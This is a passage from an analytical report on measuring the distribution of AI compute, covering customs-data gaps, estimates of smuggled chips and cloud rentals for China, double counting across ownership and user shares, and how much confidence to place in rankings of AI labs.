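Customs data don't record most GPUs under their own code either. The US Federal Reserve (2026) found that American imports under that code were far lower than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest, plausibly because the GPUs arrive inside graphics cards and servers. Analysts then have to use broader codes, which also cover equipment without AI chips, and countries sometimes classify the same product differently.

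Even when a shipment contains only AI servers, its value is hard to convert into H100e because customs officers don't record the model of the chips. $1 billion buys 29,000 H100e in H100 servers, at $25,000 per chip plus 38% for the rest of the server. The same amount buys 56,000 H100e in racks of B200s, at about $18,000 per H100e.

Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats the gap as a sign that exporters hid the servers' destination. At the two prices above, the $3.2 billion difference would buy between 93,000 and 178,000 H100e. Differences in classification could explain some of the gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove smuggling.

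Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total AI compute smuggled into China through 2025 in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e were diverted, and adjusts for false allegations, failed shipments and undetected cases. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and gives 700,000 H100e.

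The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI estimates that share at 10% to 80%.

Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between China's 5% share by owner and its 10% share by location. The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Adding the estimated 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips raises it to 8–9%, or from about 7% to 14% across the smuggling estimate's interval. A location estimate can include some smuggled chips because Chinese customs may record imports that the exporting country doesn't, as with the servers from Malaysia.

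Some chips spend a long time in transit. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. Their compute equals about half of what Chinese companies had acquired legally by the end of 2025. Whether they count as China's depends on whether the data count Hong Kong separately, and they have no user while in storage.

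Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which is generally legal under US export rules. These chips don't appear in China's share by owner or by location. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Even the lower figure is more than half of what Chinese companies own legally.

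### Which shares can be added

Shares of the same kind can be added, because each chip then has only one place in the table. Shares of different kinds often overlap:

| Sum | Does it double count? |
|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft, both as owners | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, both as users | No |
| Amazon as owner and Anthropic as user | Yes, at least 500,000 H100e of Trainium2 |
| Google as owner and DeepMind as user | Yes, nearly all of DeepMind's compute |
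| Chinese companies' legal chips and smuggled chips | No, if the smuggled chips come out of "other owners" |
| Compute in China and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad | No, but the rented part is also in the host country's share |

The hyperscalers' 71% share and the United States' 72% share cover different sets of chips. Hyperscalers own data centres in other countries, and the American total includes chips that belong to CoreWeave, xAI and many others.

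A rental contract can change compute shares by user without changing shares by owner or country. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from xAI. That compute moves from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in a table of users, but xAI still owns it and it is still in Tennessee.

### How far to trust the rankings

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is 160,000 H100e, while the 90% interval for DeepMind alone is 1.5 million wide. The chance that a ranking is wrong follows roughly from the medians and intervals, if the errors are log-normal and independent of each other:

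| Order by median | Gap | Chance that the order is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ahead of DeepMind | 160,000 H100e | 38% |
| DeepMind ahead of Anthropic | 390,000 | 21% |
| Anthropic ahead of Meta's lab | 190,000 | 32% |
| Meta's lab ahead of SpaceXAI | 380,000 | 6% |
| OpenAI ahead of Anthropic | 550,000 | 8% |

Epoch AI warns that two owners' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly certain, because both intervals include the same uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold. If Nvidia sold 10% fewer chips than estimated, Microsoft and Meta would both have fewer, and Microsoft would still be ahead. Similarly, a mistake about the power an H100 needs would move the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic in the same direction. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in 2025.

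Google's rank as the largest owner seems secure, because the lower end of its interval, 4.3 million H100e, is well above Microsoft's 3.4 million. The order of Amazon and Meta is much less certain, because they are only about 0.2 million apart and Meta's interval runs from 1.9 million to 2.8 million.

The United States' lead over China in compute by location is far larger than any of these errors. Even if smuggling were at the top of its estimated range, China would have about 14% of the world's compute. The ranking by use is less certain in theory, because Chinese companies would come close to the American total if they rented 9 million H100e. But to rent that much, they would need most of the cloud capacity that American AI labs don't use.
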